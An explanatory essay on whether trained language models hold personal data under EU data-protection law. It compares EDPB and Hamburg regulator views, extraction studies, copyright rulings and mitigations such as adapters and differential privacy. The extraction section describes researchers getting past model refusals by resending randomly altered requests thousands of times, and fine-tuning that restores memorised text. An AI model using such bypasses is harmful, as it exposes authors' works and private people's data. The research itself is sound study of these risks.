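Most deployers use a model that another company trained. If that model retains personal data, a hospital that runs it is processing the data and needs its own legal basis. The EDPB also expects the hospital to assess whether the developer trained the model unlawfully. The hospital should ask where the data came from, including whether any came from a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The assessment should be more thorough when the risk to the people in the training data is greater. A developer's declaration under the EU's AI Act that its system complies with data-protection law is relevant but not conclusive.

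The hospital might rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires it to weigh its purpose against the interests of the people concerned. If it does, the developer's unlawful training counts against it. Filters or access limits that the developer built in and the hospital cannot bypass may count in the hospital's favour.

Regulators can order a developer to erase unlawfully used data and, if proportionate, the whole model, though they may accept retraining instead. A hospital that had built its assistant on the model could then have to replace the model because of the developer's breach, so it would want a contract that covers this.

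If the model is anonymous, the developer's breach does not make the hospital's use unlawful, and the GDPR applies only to the personal data that the hospital adds. The developer's assertion that the model is anonymous is not enough on its own. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own patients' letters, it becomes a developer itself and cannot rely on anyone else's compliance. It would also have to meet the GDPR's extra restrictions on health data, which the EDPB did not analyse.

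The opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts. The EU's Court of Justice had not ruled on its approach to weights when the board adopted the opinion.

### Hamburg's argument that a model stores no personal data

Five months earlier, a discussion paper from Hamburg's data-protection authority (DPA), *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that language models do not store personal data at all.

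Its main argument is that the tokens in a language model do not point to a particular person. Before training, software cuts text into tokens, so that the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training adjusts the numbers that determine which token is likely to come next. Those numbers reflect that "ller" often follows "Mü", but the model has no entry for a person called Mia Müller. The authority contrasts this with the IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle numbers that the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, which all point to a particular person or her property.

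The Hamburg DPA also argues that extraction takes too much effort to count as a means of identifying someone. Under the court's case law, a person is identifiable only if this can be done lawfully and without disproportionate time, money or labour. An attacker needs expertise, and needs the original training data to tell a real record from one the model has made up. Bypassing a developer's safeguards might also be illegal in Germany. Researchers had reported in 2023 that an attack cost only $200, but the Hamburg DPA replied that this sum covered the queries alone, and not the researchers' skill and time or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

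On this view, a company can keep a model on its server without processing personal data, and nobody can demand that the company correct or erase the model. Unlawful training by the developer does not affect the company either. The company must still comply with the GDPR for what users enter and what the system outputs.

The token argument is weak. An ordinary text file also stores Mia Müller's name as a series of numbers, yet it still contains her name. The EDPB reasons that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Hamburg responds to a similar comparison with encryption by arguing that a key restores an encrypted text completely, while nothing restores a model's whole training set. That is true, but Mia Müller is affected if the model outputs a single passage about her.

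The argument about effort is better because the EDPB also considers cost and time relevant. The two authorities therefore disagree partly about facts, and new experiments can show which is closer to the truth.

Other regulators and lawyers have taken both sides or a position in between. Denmark's regulator compared a model to a statistical report in 2023 and, like Hamburg, concluded that the model contains no personal data. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, another German state's regulator told providers to assess whether outsiders could receive personal data as output. Vischer, a law firm, treats the prompt as the key that identifies a person, and would ask for each application whether anyone is reasonably likely to use it. Under this test, the same model might hold personal data in a public chatbot but not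 in a tool that accepts only part numbers.

### How much text researchers have extracted

Researchers had already extracted training data from language models before either authority wrote. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data, including names and phone numbers. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually output training text instead. The longest passage it reproduced verbatim was slightly over 4,000 characters. OpenAI has long since replaced both models.

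In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered far longer texts from commercial services. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract thirteen books from four models. They gave each model the opening words of a book and told it to continue exactly as in the original. Two of the models refused, so they sent these two the instruction again with random changes to its spelling, capitals and word order, up to 10,000 times, until one version worked. Once a model complied, they repeatedly asked it for more text without supplying any more of the book. To rule out coincidence, they counted only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words.

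Their results for the first Harry Potter novel were:

| Model | Altered requests before it complied | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

These figures come from the best runs, which used different settings for each model, so they cannot be used to rank the models by risk. They are also unusually high, since most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers mainly picked books that an open model was known to have memorised. But a low figure does not prove that a model has memorised little. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, and Ahmed and colleagues found that it sometimes refused a request and later complied with the same one.

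The results undermine Hamburg's claim about effort. Two models produced most of a novel for less than $10 each, in response to a plain request that is hard to call an attack. Hamburg's point about checking the output is stronger. The researchers could compare the output with the book, but a stranger who gets a name and a diagnosis from a model may not know whether they are real. A colleague or relative of the patient might know, however, and the EDPB is also concerned about inaccurate personal data that a model infers.

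Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text that it normally would not. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, as a commercial writing assistant might. In the main experiment, the training passages came only from novels by Haruki Murakami. The researchers then gave the models summaries of books by 32 other authors and collected 100 answers to each summary. They measured how much of each book the answers covered, counting runs of at least five matching words that were not already in the summary.

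Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of a book on average, and its longest matching passage was 26 words. After training on Murakami, the three models reproduced an average of 48.5% of the other authors' books, and 85–90% in the highest cases. The longest passages exceeded 460 words. The averages overstate how complete the extraction was, because about 77% of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words and less than 6% were in runs of 50 words or more.

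The researchers had good evidence that the text came from the original training rather than from the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and widely available online, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories recovered very little text. In tests of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, the original version covered up to 92% of a book. Training it to follow instructions and behave safely reduced coverage to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami then raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

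A company that tests a model only through its chat interface can therefore miss much of what the weights retain. The experiment also weakens Hamburg's argument that models normally reproduce training text only under targeted attack, because the fine-tuning data contained no requests for other authors' books. Liu and colleagues cite two studies that found a similar effect when the fine-tuning data contained personal information.

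The models also reproduced passages nobody had asked for. For GPT-4o, about 40% of the matching runs longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the summary described, often one with a similar theme. If a model fine-tuned on patients' letters behaved the same way, a doctor's question about one patient might bring up a sentence about another with similar symptoms, and the EDPB's test covers such accidental disclosures.

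### Famous books and records seen once

Famous books are easy for a model to memorise because the internet is full of copies and quotations. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.704) between a book's number of ratings on the book-review site Goodreads and how much of it the models reproduced. In the January study, all four models failed at the first step on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance novel, although it was in a collection of pirated books that developers have commonly used for training.

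A customer's address that appeared on one web page is much more like *The Duchess War* than *Harry Potter*. It is probably even harder to extract, because the attacker may not know how the record begins and it appeared only once among trillions of words of training data. The book experiments are therefore poor evidence that an ordinary person's details can be extracted from a general-purpose model. They are more relevant to public figures, whose details appear on thousands of pages.

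They do not show that a record seen once is safe, though. Some of the passages Carlini's team extracted in 2020 appeared in only one training document. The EDPB's test also requires a company to consider the most exposed person in the training data, who may have an unusual name or a distinctive record.

The comparison also changes if the manufacturer fine-tunes a model on 5,000 customer files, because each file is a much larger part of the training than any single web page was. Developers often repeat a small dataset, so the model may train on each file three or four times, and the same customer may appear in dozens of emails. Even the Hamburg DPA acknowledged that attackers had sometimes made fine-tuned models reproduce training data, including information about people. Neither book study measured how often this happens with customer files, so the manufacturer would have to test its own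 model.

The manufacturer could test this by adding invented customers to the files before training and trying to extract them afterwards. This avoids Hamburg's problem of checking the output, because the manufacturer knows what it planted. An invented customer should appear about as often as a real one, since a test with a customer planted in one file would be weak evidence about a customer who appears in forty.

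### The Munich and London rulings on copies in a model

In November 2025, two courts ruled on copyright cases within a week of each other and disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training data.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over lyrics by nine authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics verbatim in response to simple questions. The court largely ruled for GEMA. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, it found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in two versions of the model and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. Mondaq reports that the supporting evidence included the model often giving the next token of the lyrics a probability close to 100%.

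OpenAI relied on an exception that lets companies copy works for text and data mining. The Munich Regional Court applied the exception to assembling the training material but not to the training itself, according to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025). It ordered OpenAI not to reproduce the lyrics or store them on infrastructure in Germany. An appeal was still pending in September 2026. In July, the same court ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno (*KI-Urteil*, 2026). That judgment is not yet final either.

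In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain (Tobitt, 2025). According to Adde (2026), the remaining question in *Getty Images v Stability AI* was whether importing the finished model into Britain and distributing it infringed Getty's rights. It could do so only if the model was an "infringing copy".

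Judge Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy, Mondaq reports. But she held that it would have to contain a copy, and that being trained on copies is not enough. Barry Sookman (2025) quotes her finding that Stable Diffusion's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" and are purely the product of learned patterns. Getty got permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

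The courts had different evidence, which may explain much of the disagreement. The Munich judges were satisfied that the lyrics came from the model, while the London judge found that the model in her case did not contain the images. Liu and colleagues, including the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, think the London judge might have found a basis for infringement if Getty had shown that the weights retained copies. If they are right, both judgments are compatible with deciding model by model, as the EDPB recommends. The Munich ruling is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's token argument, because lyrics break into tokens just as names do.

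Neither court interpreted the GDPR. Copyright protects an author's wording, while the GDPR protects personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. If a model can output the fact that Mia Müller has diabetes in new wording, it may hold her personal data without containing a copy of any document. Conversely, a model can memorise a novel that contains nothing about a real person.

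Companies may also be liable for outputs, whatever courts decide about weights. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice has suggested Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright. Hamburg's data protection authority also applies the GDPR in full to a system's outputs.

### Protecting the data used for fine-tuning

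Suppose the manufacturer fine-tunes one model on its customer files and its confidential method for diagnosing faults, then gives the model to all its staff. No access control can let engineers use what the model learned from the method while keeping that knowledge from salespeople, because both groups use the same weights. For the same reason, the manufacturer can't withdraw only that access when an engineer moves to sales. If a customer asks for erasure, the manufacturer can delete her file, but reliably removing its influence from the weights may require retraining the model without it.

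A provider's promise not to train its own models on customers' data does not help with this, since the manufacturer ordered the training itself.

Bhatt and colleagues' remedy is a separate model for each group of people who may read all the same documents. Developers can do this without storing many complete models by leaving a shared base model unchanged and training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each group. With 40 dealers, the manufacturer would have one base model and 40 adapters, and a dealer's login would load only his own adapter. If a dealer left, the manufacturer could delete his adapter without retraining the others.

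The drawback is that each adapter learns from less data. One dealer may have only 50 old tenders, too few to teach a model much, and he gets no benefit from the other 1,950. The manufacturer also has to test and update 40 adapters, and retrain an adapter whenever someone in its group loses the right to see a document it was trained on.

A model cannot memorise data that was removed before training, so the manufacturer can delete names, phone numbers and prices from its files or replace them with invented ones. Despite its view of weights, the Hamburg DPA recommends using as little personal data as possible for fine-tuning and preferring synthetic data where suitable. Removing duplicates also helps, because models are more likely to memorise repeated text.

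Automatic removal tools miss some details, and a letter without a name can still identify someone. For example, a reader in a small town may know who runs the only bakery with a 40-year-old oven. Removal also works badly for trade secrets. The manufacturer can remove customers from its fault reports without losing much, but it cannot remove the diagnostic method if that is what it wants the model to learn. It can keep details that change from case to case, such as a customer's current price, in a document store, where software can check permissions before each answer, and fine-tune the model on format and style.

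**Differential privacy.** The limit that this method puts on any one record's influence has an exact definition. Take two training sets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. Let *M* be the training procedure, which involves some randomness, and let *S* be any set of models it might produce. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every *S*,

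Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

A smaller value of ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, usually far below one divided by the number of records.

For example, suppose an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a customer's phone number by luck from a model that wasn't trained on her file. If the manufacturer includes her file and trains with ε = 1, that chance can rise to at most about 2.7 in a million, plus δ. With ε = 8, the limit is about 3,000 in a million, or 0.3%, plus δ. A company that advertises differential privacy without giving its ε therefore hasn't disclosed how strong the protection is.

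In the usual method of training with differential privacy, software works out how each record would change the weights, caps each change at a fixed maximum, and adds random noise to the total before updating the model. The guarantee still holds however anyone later questions or fine-tunes the model, as long as they do not use the original records again. Refusal training offers no such assurance, as the Llama experiment showed. The guarantee also covers every record, even the most unusual, which suits the EDPB's requirement that the risk be insignificant for any person. The EDPB names differential privacy as an example of a technique that regulators should look for, but it does not say how low ε must be.

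The noise that protects the data also reduces accuracy, because it hides some of what the model should learn. The loss is usually worse with small datasets, where each record matters more, and with rare cases. A model trained this way might handle common faults well but miss one that occurs twice a year. Training also takes more computing power and memory, because the software has to limit each record's effect separately. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so anything the base model had already memorised remains in the model.

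The guarantee of differential privacy also weakens quickly when the same information appears in many records. If a customer appears in ten files and the manufacturer treats each file as one record, the factor of e^ε becomes e^(10ε). With ε = 1, that is about 22,000 rather than 2.7. The manufacturer can fix this by treating everything about one customer as a single record, though this requires more noise. It cannot do the same for a diagnostic method that appears in 500 reports because, as Bhatt and colleagues argued, protecting so many documents together spoils the model. Differential privacy therefore suits customer files much better than trade secrets. For the method, the manufacturer would do better to train a separate model and restrict it to the engineers who may already read the reports.
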